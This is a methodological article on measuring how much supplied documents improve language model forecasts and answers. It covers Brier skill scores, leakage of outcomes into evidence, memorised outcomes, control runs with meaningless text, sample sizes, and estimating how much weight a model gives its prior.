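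A day before the matches, the average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.535 closed-book and 0.512 open-book. The skill is 1 − 0.512/0.535, or 0.043, which matches the 4.3% reduction the paper reports. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in Brier score was 0.0044 to 0.0403. If the closed-book average is treated as fixed, the skill is between about 0.01 and 0.08, so the gain from search is probably real but small.

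The figure also measures the gain from offering search, whether or not the model used it. The researchers observed a search in only 84.5% of open-book forecasts, and the rate for individual models ranged from 48.4% to 100%. A model can't gain from pages it doesn't open, so the figure may understate how much the pages helped the models that read them.

A skill of 0.043 looks poor partly because the formula measures progress towards a perfect score. Wheatcroft (2019) objects to skill scores on this ground in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, using football as one of his examples. Even with a perfect model of the world, a forecaster without perfect observations could give only probabilities for a match. The denominator therefore includes some improvement that no forecaster can achieve. Wheatcroft would prefer to base it on the best achievable score, but notes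 that in practice nobody knows what that score is.

Bookmakers offer a rough substitute. Their closing odds, after removal of the profit margin, had a Brier score of 0.498. The same open-book forecasts look very different depending on the reference:

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Skill of the open-book forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each outcome | 0.667 | 0.23 |
| The models' own closed-book forecasts | 0.535 | 0.043 |
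| Bookmakers' closing odds | 0.498 | −0.03 |

If we treat the bookmakers' score as the best achievable, search closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the models' closed-book score. The comparison isn't exact, because closing odds include news from the final day. The models may also have partly copied the odds, since their written explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with search than without. If so, the gain still came from documents, but it is weaker evidence of their ability to weigh team news.

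### Other choices of reference

Some evaluations use "Brier skill score" for a comparison with a different reference, and then the figure answers another question.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a baseline of making no prediction. Its agents, models that can search and take actions over many steps, forecast 330 news events from January to March 2026 while dated articles arrived day by day. An agent names up to five possible outcomes and gives each a probability. Its score on a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. An agent scores 0 if it declines to predict, 1 if it is fully confident in the right answer, and −1 if it is fully confident in a wrong one.

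The paper uses the example of predicting the winner of the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. A forecast of 55% for Seattle, 25% for the Chiefs and 10% for the 49ers scores 0.725. A forecast of 55% for the Chiefs, 20% for the Bills, 15% for Seattle and 10% for the 49ers scores −0.075, which is worse than the 0 for giving no forecast, even though it includes the right answer.

GPT-5.5 did best, with its top prediction right on about 25% of questions, while several open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) scored below zero in their standard set-ups. These scores help a user judge whether a forecast is useful, but they don't separate what the agent already knew from what it read. One of the paper's side experiments comes closer to separating them by comparing GPT-5.5 with and without the new articles. Final accuracy was 24.8% when fresh news arrived each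 day and 17.9% when the collection stayed frozen at the first day, a normalised gain of 0.08. The frozen run isn't a context-free prior either, because the model could still search older articles.

Abstention is a convenient reference because its error is 1 on every question. Dividing by that error changes nothing, so scores can be averaged over questions without trouble. The difference between a model's scores with and without documents is then the drop in its Brier score. Abstention also suits refusals, which can count as forecasts with no probability on any answer.

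The *base rate* is another common choice of reference. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its reference forecast gave every question in a period the same probability, the share of that period's questions that resolved "yes". This forecast had a Brier score of about 0.216 on questions that resolved after the Claude models' assumed training cutoffs.

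Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, scored 0.183, which is a skill of 0.15. Three other Claude models from late 2025 had skills between 0.11 and 0.14. Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the 7-billion-parameter version was worse, with a skill of −0.08. The models saw only the question, so these figures measure the quality of their priors without any document. They could serve as the first half of a test like the football one, and the second half would ask the same questions again with documents.

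### Objections, and what to report

Comparisons between models can easily mislead when each model is measured against its own reference. Suppose one model goes from 50% to 80% correct with documents, and a better-informed one goes from 90% to 92%. Their normalised gains are 0.60 and 0.20, though most users would rather have the second model. Errors in the answer key also limit the second model's gain more. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that reads the documents perfectly scores 97%, so the first model could reach a gain of 0.94 and the second only 0.70.

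The remedy is to also report scores against a common reference. If the questions have four options, chance is 25%, and with documents the two models score 0.73 and 0.89 against it. The gain over the prior measures what the documents added, while the score against chance measures how good the final answers were. In the worked example, the common reference could be 50% on every question. Against that reference, the model's prior on the first five questions has a skill of −0.50, which is worse than a coin flip, and its answers with documents have a skill of only 0.24. Much of the 0.49 gain over its own prior therefore came from getting back to the level of a coin flip.

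Goel and colleagues tried to equalise the start more directly by giving every agent the initial forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus, and letting each improve on them. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 by less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly at all. None reached zero, the score for abstaining. The design removes differences in starting knowledge from the score, but it also tests something slightly different, because each agent has to correct forecasts it may not agree with.

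A model also gets a higher gain if it withholds, even unintentionally, answers it knows when it has no document. On Chen and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, GPT-5 mini has a normalised gain of 0.86 when the prior is measured using the usual prompt with an empty context, but only 0.58 when it is measured using the best-guess prompt. The model's use of the documents is the same in both cases. Ranking models by this gain therefore rewards those that refuse most readily when they have no document. Requiring an answer in both runs helps, as does publishing the prior score, so that readers can spot an implausibly low one.

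Overconfidence in the prior also inflates the gain. Gneiting and Raftery note that climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction, because events with a long-run frequency of 30% get a forecast of 30%. A model's prior may not be calibrated. Suppose a model puts 95% on its answer to every yes/no question but is right only 60% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.3625. If a text that supplies no facts makes the model more cautious, so that it puts 60% on the same answers, the score falls to 0.24. The skill is then 0.34, meaning the error has fallen by about a third, although the answers haven't changed.

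To detect this, the evaluator can split the Brier score into three parts, as Li, Li and Cong do for their forecasts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so a smaller value is better. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and *uncertainty* depends only on how often the event happens. In the example, the event is that the model's answer is right, and all of the improvement comes from reliability. A document that informs the model should also raise its resolution or its accuracy. Another safeguard is to recalibrate the prior on a separate set of questions before using it as the reference.

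The skill formula can also reward a model for reporting a probability it doesn't believe. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are "generally improper, even if the underlying scoring rule S is proper". This is because the reference's error depends on the outcome. Suppose the prior gave "yes" 80% on a single yes/no question. The reference error is 0.04 if the answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no", so an error of the same size lowers skill sixteen times as much when the answer is "yes". If the model believes after reading that the chance of "yes" is 50%, its expected skill is −2.3 if it reports 50% and about 0.26 if it reports 94%.

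With many pooled questions, no single outcome changes the denominator much, so the advantage of misreporting shrinks. Gneiting and Raftery credit Allan Murphy with showing this for the Brier skill score in 1973, and add that a later claim that the score is fully proper was wrong. The problem is minor in an ordinary test, since a model doesn't usually know how the evaluator will score it. It becomes serious if developers train a model or choose its prompts to maximise the skill score. They should optimise the Brier or log score instead and use the skill score only to report the result.

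Small tests also bias the skill score. Wheatcroft considers two forecasting systems whose errors are independent and equally large on average, so the true skill is zero. With N cases, the expected skill score based on squared error is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 cases and −0.02 for 100. The plain difference between the two average scores has no such bias. These exact figures don't apply to one model answering with and without documents, because its two sets of answers aren't independent, but dividing by a noisy baseline score can still cause bias.

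Wheatcroft concludes that raw scores are usually more informative than skill scores, especially for the logarithmic score, where differences can be read in bits. His argument is persuasive for small tests and for reports that would give the skill score alone. The skill score still usefully shows how much of the model's original error has gone. A good report gives the Brier score of both runs, their difference with a confidence interval, the skill over the model's own prior, and the skill over a reference shared by all models. To get the interval, the evaluator should resample whole questions, keeping each question's two answers together. Schröder and colleagues likewise based their significance test on differences within each match, so that easy and hard matches affected both conditions equally.

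### What a negative score means

Intuitively, more information shouldn't hurt. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this for an ideal Bayesian, who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Looking at evidence can never lower an ideal Bayesian's expected score if obtaining it uses no resources.

The proof is short when the score is proper. Let *Q* be the Bayesian's probabilities before reading and *Q*ₑ the probabilities after reading evidence *e*. Because the score is proper, once *e* is known, reporting *Q*ₑ has an expected score at least as good as reporting *Q*. This holds for every possible *e*, so it also holds on average over all of them. The average expected score from always reporting *Q* is the score the Bayesian expected before reading, so the Bayesian can't expect reading to make the score worse.

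The guarantee holds on average, so even an ideal reader can do worse than the prior on a single question. Suppose the prior on a yes/no question is 50%, and the document comes from a source that is right 80% of the time. The ideal reader assigns 80% to whichever answer the document gives. On average, the squared error drops from 0.25 to 0.04 on four questions out of five and rises to 0.64 on the fifth. The mean error is 0.16, for a skill of 0.36. A bad score on one question, like the sixth in the worked example, therefore doesn't prove that the model used the document badly.

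If skill is clearly negative over many questions, one possible explanation is that the documents are less reliable than the model assumed. If the source in the example were right only 40% of the time and the model still trusted it at 80%, the average error would be 0.40 and the skill −0.60. The model would have updated correctly from a false assumption. Tests with planted errors create this mismatch by design, so a negative score on them may reflect the choice of documents, or an instruction to follow them, more than any weakness in reading.

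The model may also update badly by misreading a passage, getting distracted by irrelevant text, or becoming more confident for no reason. In *FutureSim*, when GPT-5.5 ran for the whole simulated period with no new articles, it kept strengthening its existing predictions, and its score ended below zero. An ideal Bayesian would not grow more confident by reconsidering evidence it had already taken into account. Finally, the two runs may not be comparable, for instance because the prompt with documents also changed how the model states probabilities.

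A positive score doesn't show that the model used the evidence well. With the source that is right 80% of the time, a reader who believes it completely has an average squared error of 0.20, and so does a reader who moves only to 60%. Both have a skill of 0.20, compared with the ideal reader's 0.36, but the first trusts the document too much and the second too little. Telling them apart requires an estimate of the prior weight, meaning how strongly the original belief carries over into the new one. Answer leakage could also inflate either score, if the document gives away an outcome that its writer shouldn't have known.

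## Check that the gain is real

A model can get a positive skill score without reading the documents carefully. For instance, the documents may already contain the answer, or the model may have changed its answers only because its input grew longer. An evaluator can test for most of these problems with one extra run or baseline.

### When the writer of the evidence knows the outcome

People who build tests often write or select the documents after they know the right answers. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, November 2026) measured how much this matters, using 40 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold. All the questions resolved after the training cutoffs of the seven models tested: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model gave a probability at four levels of evidence: none, neutral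 background, a short factual summary, and corroborating facts with some analysis.

A language model wrote two versions of the evidence. It was given the question's outcome for only one version, with instructions not to reveal it.

| Writer of the evidence | Average probability on the truth, no evidence | With full evidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the outcome | 0.521 | 0.687 | 0.166 |
| Did not know it | 0.519 | 0.566 | 0.047 |

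About 72% of the apparent effect disappears when the writer doesn't know the outcome. Jenkins and Cardei had audited the first version for hindsight phrases and for dates from the time of the resolution, and found explicit leakage in only 1.67% of cases, so reading the documents would not have revealed the problem. A writer who knows the outcome can favor it by choosing and emphasizing certain facts, even if no sentence reveals it.

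They give two possible explanations for the difference and say they can't fully separate them. The writer who knew the outcome may have picked and strengthened the facts that pointed to it, or the other writer may have produced weaker evidence because the decisive facts on some questions came out only shortly before those questions resolved. If the second explanation is right, part of the larger rise is a proper response to better evidence. Either way, the size of the gain depends on how the documents were made as well as on the models, so whoever writes or selects the documents should not know the answers.

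*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity by splitting its test items. It compares a model's verdicts on claims when the evidence can come from any date with its verdicts when the evidence must predate the claim. For 54% of the claims, no dated earlier evidence existed, so the model had no evidence in the restricted run, and part of the gap between the two runs came from that absence. Both runs had evidence for the other 46%, and the gap measures hindsight in the strict sense only for those claims.

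### Later information in search results

Forecasting tests often use past events because the outcomes are already known. Evaluators then try to limit the documents to those available before a cutoff date, usually with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions, with about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

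They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, forecast 93 questions with different groups of the Google pages. Their Brier scores translate directly into skill over the model's own prior:

| Documents supplied | Brier score | Skill over no documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | n/a |
| Pages with no later information | 0.242 | 0.01 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 | 0.56 |

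An evaluator who trusted the date filter could have concluded that reading cut the model's error by more than half, when the model gained almost nothing from pages that didn't leak the answer. The 0.56 is higher than a typical search would give, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer and the model saw only the leaky pages. The same model judged which pages leaked, though its ratings agreed fairly well with two human annotators' ratings.

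Later information gets past the filter in several ways. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a 2021 cutoff, Google returned a database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page, a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025, listed no war, which nearly answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

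Search rankings can leak later knowledge even when the pages themselves have not changed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently, although few people outside the field had a reason to look for them until the pandemic. No filter on individual pages can fix this, because the pages' dates are correct. The remedy is to search a collection saved at the time, using a simple method, such as word matching, that contains no later knowledge.

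The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question written in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", in a 2025 test that includes only resolved questions. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have resolved yet and the answer must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction. A model that makes this deduction will do well with or without documents, which leaves less room for the documents to improve its score. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have resolved by the time of the test.

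### Later information in the model's memory

If the training text reported the outcome, the prior is too good and the documents seem to add too little. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why even a faint memory matters. Let *b* be the squared error of the forecast that the model would have made honestly, and suppose memory moves that forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth. The remaining error is (1 − *w*)²*b*, so memory has removed

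*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *w*(2 − *w*)*b*

When *w* is one half, memory removes three quarters of the squared error. For example, if a model would forecast 60% without any memory of the event, and the event happened, its squared error is 0.16. A half-strength memory raises the forecast to 80% and cuts the error to 0.04. If documents then bring the forecast to 90% in either case, the skill is 0.94 without the memory and 0.75 with it.

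The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately have more information about the period close to their cutoff, and scores alone can't distinguish that from leakage. Zhang and Stadie instead subtract the change in scores for a comparable model whose training data could not have included the outcomes. The match has to be close. When they substituted the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055 for a model that had shown no significant leakage against a better match.

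It is simpler to use events from after the model's release. A stated cutoff is a weaker guarantee that the model hasn't seen an event. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, could give the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping if the prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023. They add that it might have guessed the date from earlier news of the plans.

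A model can score above chance on a closed-book test without remembering the outcomes. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Their comparison group included small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. Models that could not have known most of the outcomes still ranked a strong quarter above a weak one up to 64% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, apparently because they associated certain dates and eras with growth. Six of seven modern open models did better on the same questions than a reader with no memory of the outcomes, which is much better evidence of memory than beating chance.

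### Evidence that contains someone else's answer

A document can contain no later information and still include someone else's answer to the question. Prediction markets are the clearest example, because their prices combine the forecasts of many traders, and a model that finds the price can do well by repeating it.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting benchmark, includes the market price in some of its prompts. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the exact price.

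*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a model would get by copying the market price. On the benchmark's index, higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since many entrants don't publish their prompts and could have found the price elsewhere.

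The check is to score the copied answer as a second reference forecast. For one set of market questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives Brier scores of 0.096 for the market price, 0.109 for the best language model from an earlier study, which had access to the price, and 0.075 for the AIA system. Relative to the price, the earlier model had a skill of −0.14 and the AIA system 0.22, though both might have shown a sizeable gain over their own priors.

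Evaluators can also hide the price, as *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) did by blocking prediction-market sites. When the price was available, every model tested had a Brier score (lower is better) between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189. Hiding it raised the scores of the four frontier models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 0.055 to 0.075. If only one of two models finds the price, a comparison could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order. Hiding the price is suitable for testing how well a model weighs raw evidence. To test whether a model can add to what people already believe, evaluators can supply the price and use it as the reference.

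The same applies to a medical report that ends with a diagnosis, or a web page that reviews the arguments and then gives a verdict. Copying the stated answer is right when the task is to look something up, but if the test is meant to show that a model can reason from evidence, the evaluator should remove that answer or report the score a model would get by copying it.

### Headroom and regression to the mean

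A gain also depends on where the model started. Jenkins and Cardei summarize each model's response as an *update slope*, the slope of a straight line fitted to its probabilities on the true answer at the four levels of evidence. Call these probabilities *a*₀ to *a*₃. The standard least-squares formula gives

slope = −0.3*a*₀ − 0.1*a*₁ + 0.1*a*₂ + 0.3*a*₃

Suppose that the probability never falls as evidence accumulates. For a given start *a*₀, the slope is steepest when *a*₁ is as low as possible and *a*₂ and *a*₃ are as high as possible. That means *a*₁ = *a*₀ and *a*₂ = *a*₃ = 1, and the formula becomes

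largest slope = 0.4 × (1 − *a*₀)

The headroom, 1 − *a*₀, limits the slope. A model that starts at 0.5 can have a slope of up to 0.20, but one that starts at 0.9 can't exceed 0.04, however well it uses the evidence. In the experiment, 66% of the individual sequences fell at some point, so Jenkins and Cardei apply this limit to each model's average, where the drops were small.

The ceiling limits what is possible but doesn't predict what models will do. On average, the seven models used 34% of their available slope when the writer knew the outcome and 8.5% when it did not. Models with worse priors had steeper slopes on the Manifold questions and on a set about armed conflict, but shallower slopes on ForecastBench questions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a weak prior will produce a large gain and has to check on the data at hand.

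Dividing by the headroom, as the skill score and normalised gain do, is a partial remedy. It assumes that improvement gets harder near the top. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), a study of physics teaching, found that this biases the normalised gain toward groups with higher starting scores. This is another reason to report the raw change as well.

Noise in the measured prior can also create a false gain, through regression to the mean. A model might have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The evaluator samples ten answers per question and picks out the questions with three or fewer right, which average 26%. If the evaluator samples those questions again, still without a document, accuracy will return to about 50%, a gain of 24 points with no evidence supplied. Sorting questions by whether the prior was right or wrong likewise produces false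 gains on the "wrong" questions and false losses on the "right" ones. Evaluators can avoid this by sorting the questions with one batch of no-document answers and using a separate batch as the baseline for measuring the gain.

Correlating gains with priors is risky for a related reason. The gain is the final score minus the starting score, so it can correlate with the starting score even when the two scores are unrelated. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on how patients recover, gives the standard example. If the two scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the starting score and the change is −0.71. Oldham's 1962 method instead correlates the change with the average of the two scores, which gives zero in this case. When Jenkins and Cardei applied it to their seven models, a correlation of −0.55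 shrank to −0.02, so the original figure was mostly an artifact of the arithmetic.

For these reasons they recommend conditioning on the prior, which means comparing cases that started from the same place. The evaluator does this by adding the prior's score to the regression. When a model starts far from the truth, it has room for large moves but also tends to end with a large error, which makes large moves look less useful than they are. An extra 0.1 of movement toward the truth per level, over the first two steps, went with a final Brier score 0.05 lower without the prior in the regression and 0.17 lower with it. Part of that association may reflect forecasts remaining near the truth once they get there.

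### Meaningless text as a control

Any added text can change a model's answers, as the experiment with pseudo-words in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) showed. Zhang and colleagues ran it on eight models with ten different meaningless texts. They took 20 answers to each question without added text and 20 with it, two for each text. For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the meaningless text minus its accuracy without it. From these changes they calculate two measures. *Instability* is the average size of the change in either direction:

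instability = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop on the tenth of questions that suffered most. If *m* is that number of questions,

worst-tail degradation = −(1/*m*) × (sum of the *m* lowest Δᵢ)

Both measures come out above zero even if the text has no effect, because they take absolute values or pick out the worst cases, so random differences between samples don't cancel. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy in two sets of 20 answers differs by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate this *noise floor* by repeatedly drawing both sets from the no-text answers and averaging each measure over the draws. They then subtract the floor from the measured value.

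The table gives results in percentage points for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models ran with reasoning off, except Gemini, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Average change | Instability, raw | Instability, corrected | Worst tail, raw | Worst tail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 28.9 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 65.3 | 53.2 |
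| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 34.0 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning, and these are its highest corrected figures on any of the four benchmarks. More than half of its raw worst-tail figure was noise. Mistral-Large-3 had the worst tail of all eight models. Its average accuracy fell by only three points, but it lost 53 points on the most affected tenth of questions, even after the correction.

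Gemini's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.7% when it was given text that contained no information, a normalised gain of 0.20. If a real document had raised it to 75%, an evaluator with only a no-document baseline would credit the document with almost 18 points. Its content would probably account for only about nine of them, because meaningless text alone added 8.5. This estimate is rough, since the effects of adding text and of its content may not simply add up, but leaving out the control would be worse.

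Evaluators should therefore do a meaningless-text run as well as a no-document run. The meaningless-text run can't replace the no-document run, because the text can lower the baseline, as it did with Mistral-Large-3, and make the documents seem more helpful than they are. Each model needs its own meaningless-text run. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the average correlation between pairs of models in how individual questions changed was 0.00, so knowing which questions are fragile for one model is almost no help in predicting which are fragile for another. The text should also be about as long as the real documents, because longer texts generally had larger effects, though even ten tokens had some. Zhang and colleagues found similar instability with random web pages, which affected partly different questions. An evaluator with the resources for a fourth run could use such pages.

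Letting a model reason reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 was told to work step by step, its corrected worst-tail figure on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

Models that expose token probabilities allow a correction that takes less work. Arunkumar and colleagues replace the document with "N/A", read the model's log-odds between the two possible answers, and subtract them from the log-odds with the real document. This removes a constant lean toward one answer, but "N/A" doesn't reproduce the effect of a long input.

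### How many questions a test needs

In the experiment by Jenkins and Cardei, differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variance in final Brier scores, and differences between models explained 0.5%. In two other question sets, questions explained 77% and 61% of the variance, and models explained 3.2% and 7.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, but a different draw of 40 questions could easily change a model's score more than replacing the model would.

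Seven models answering 40 questions produce 280 sets of forecasts, but these cover only 40 events. Adding models or repeating answers doesn't make up for having few questions, because neither reduces the differences between questions.

It also makes paired tests essential. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends them because two sets of scores on the same questions usually rise and fall together. If *A* and *B* are the scores on one question, the variance of their difference is

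Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term is zero when the two sets of questions are unrelated. With the shares that Jenkins and Cardei found, two models' scores on the same question would have a correlation of about 0.86. Comparing the models question by question would then take about a seventh as many questions as comparing their averages on separate sets of questions. A model's scores with and without documents may be less correlated, especially if the documents change many answers, so the saving could be smaller.

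The smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 times its standard error. Zhang and Stadie apply this rule to their own results, and an evaluator can use it to plan a test. If the drop in Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, detecting an average drop of 0.05 takes (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.05)², or about 125 questions. With 40 questions, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.09.

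Questions about the same event or document are not independent, so the standard error has to account for clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. That paper's method also includes a useful final test, comparing two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Here, the evaluator would treat half of the no-document answers as if they came from the run with documents. If the analysis still finds a gain, it is flawed.

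### What to report

A report of a measured gain should state:

- the exact model, its release date and training cutoff, and its reasoning setting
- both prompts, how the evaluator obtained probabilities, and how often the model declined to answer in each run
- where the documents came from, their dates, and whether the person or model that wrote or chose them knew the answers
- the number of questions, how many are independent, and the number of answers per question
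- the scores with and without documents, the paired difference with a confidence interval, and the skill over the model's own prior
- how many wrong answers the documents corrected and how many right ones they spoiled
- the score with meaningless text of similar length, and the noise floor
- the score from copying any answer or forecast that the documents contain

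## Estimate how much weight the model gives its prior

A skill score shows whether documents improved a model's answers, but not how the model combined them with its prior. In the earlier example of a source that is right 80% of the time, a reader who trusted it too much and one who trusted it too little had the same skill score, though they need opposite corrections.

To tell them apart, the evaluator has to compare how far a model's belief moved with how far the evidence should have moved it. This is awkward to do with probabilities, because equally strong evidence can move one belief from 50% to 80% and another only from 90% to 97%. In log-odds, both moves are the same size.

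### Bayes' rule in log-odds

The *odds* of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

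Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the answer were right, divided by how probable it would be if the answer were wrong. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of the evidence

A source that is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions has a likelihood ratio of 4, so its answer should shift a reader's log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whatever the reader's prior. If it says "yes", readers who had "yes" at 20%, 50% and 90% should move to 50%, 80% and 97%. A high prior limits the log gain and the update slope, but not the change in log-odds, because log-odds have no upper limit.

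Measuring how much weight a model gives its prior requires questions on which the model leaned one way before it read the evidence. If its prior is exactly 50%, the prior log-odds are zero, and multiplying them by any weight still gives zero. The two readers in the example both start at 50%, so they differ only in how much they credit the source. The cautious one, who moves to 60%, gives it 0.41 nats when the correct amount is 1.39.

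### A weight for the prior and a tilt from the evidence

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, let the prior count for more or less than Bayes' rule allows. In their experiments, the evidence is a proposed answer from a user or a tool. Their equation compares the log-odds of that answer against another one, such as the truth, before and after the model sees the proposal:

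final log-odds = (1 + *a*) × prior log-odds + evidence tilt

The *prior weight*, 1 + *a*, is the share of the original log-odds that carries over. The *evidence tilt* is how strongly the proposal pushes the model toward the answer it names.

Suppose a model's prior favors the correct answer over a wrong one by 4 to 1, and a document adds 2 nats to the wrong answer's log-odds. The wrong answer starts with log-odds of −ln 4, or −1.39. With a prior weight of 1, its final log-odds are −1.39 + 2 = 0.61, a probability of 0.65. With a prior weight of 0.4, they are −0.55 + 2 = 1.45, a probability of 0.81. The lower weight makes the wrong answer more probable because it discounts a prior that was correct.

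The same discount helps when the prior is wrong. The table shows both weights applied to all four combinations, each with a 4-to-1 prior and a push of 2 nats.

| Prior favors | Document favors | Probability of the truth, weight 1 | Probability of the truth, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wrong answer | Truth | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Truth | Wrong answer | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | Wrong answer | 0.03 | 0.07 |

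These gains and losses nearly cancel in a skill score. Suppose the prior is right on 80% of questions and the documents on 88%, as odds of 4 to 1 and a push of 2 nats imply, and their errors are independent. The ideal reader then has a skill of 0.47 over the prior. The reader with a weight of 0.4 discards 60% of the prior's log-odds, yet its skill is only 0.05 lower, at 0.42. A reader that kept the whole prior but underrated the documents could also score 0.42.

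### How to estimate the weight

A single answer isn't enough to separate the prior weight from the tilt. The wrong answer in the example would also reach 0.81 if the prior weight were 1 and the tilt were 2.83 nats. Psychologists have the same problem with people who revise their beliefs too little, a pattern called conservatism. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that the pattern alone doesn't show whether people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence.

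Kawada and Kellis separate the prior weight from the tilt by proposing several different wrong answers to the same problem. They record the log-probability the model gives each answer unprompted, then propose it and measure its final log-odds against the correct answer. If the tilt is the same for every proposal, the slope of final log-odds on prior log-odds is the prior weight. For example, two wrong answers might have prior log-odds of −1 and −5 nats and final log-odds of 3 and 1.4 nats. The gap between them shrinks from 4 nats to 1.6, so the prior weight is 1.6/4 = 0.4 and the tilt is 3 − 0.4 × (−1) = 3.4 nats.

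An ideal Bayesian has a slope of 1 because the prior enters Bayes' rule exactly once. If one answer starts 4 nats ahead of another, equally strong evidence for each should leave it 4 nats ahead. A slope above 1 means the model counts the prior more than once, and a slope below 1 means it ignores part of it.

This benchmark assumes that the model's stated prior is well calibrated. A model that puts 95% on answers that are right only 60% of the time has stated log-odds of 2.94 when 0.41 would be accurate. Someone who knew this would give the stated prior a weight of about 0.14 (0.41/2.94). *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring excessive deference to users, therefore recalibrates the prior against known answers before calculating what a Bayesian would conclude.

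Noise in the measured prior also lowers the slope. Suppose the true prior log-odds have a standard deviation of one nat across questions and most priors are near 50%. An ideal Bayesian would then seem to give its prior a weight of about 0.71 if the evaluator estimated each prior from 10 samples, and about 0.93 with 50. Kawada and Kellis avoid this by reading exact log-probabilities from the models. An evaluator who has to sample should correct for the noise or use many samples, because otherwise a model will seem to discount its prior even when it doesn't.

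### Prior weights in twelve models

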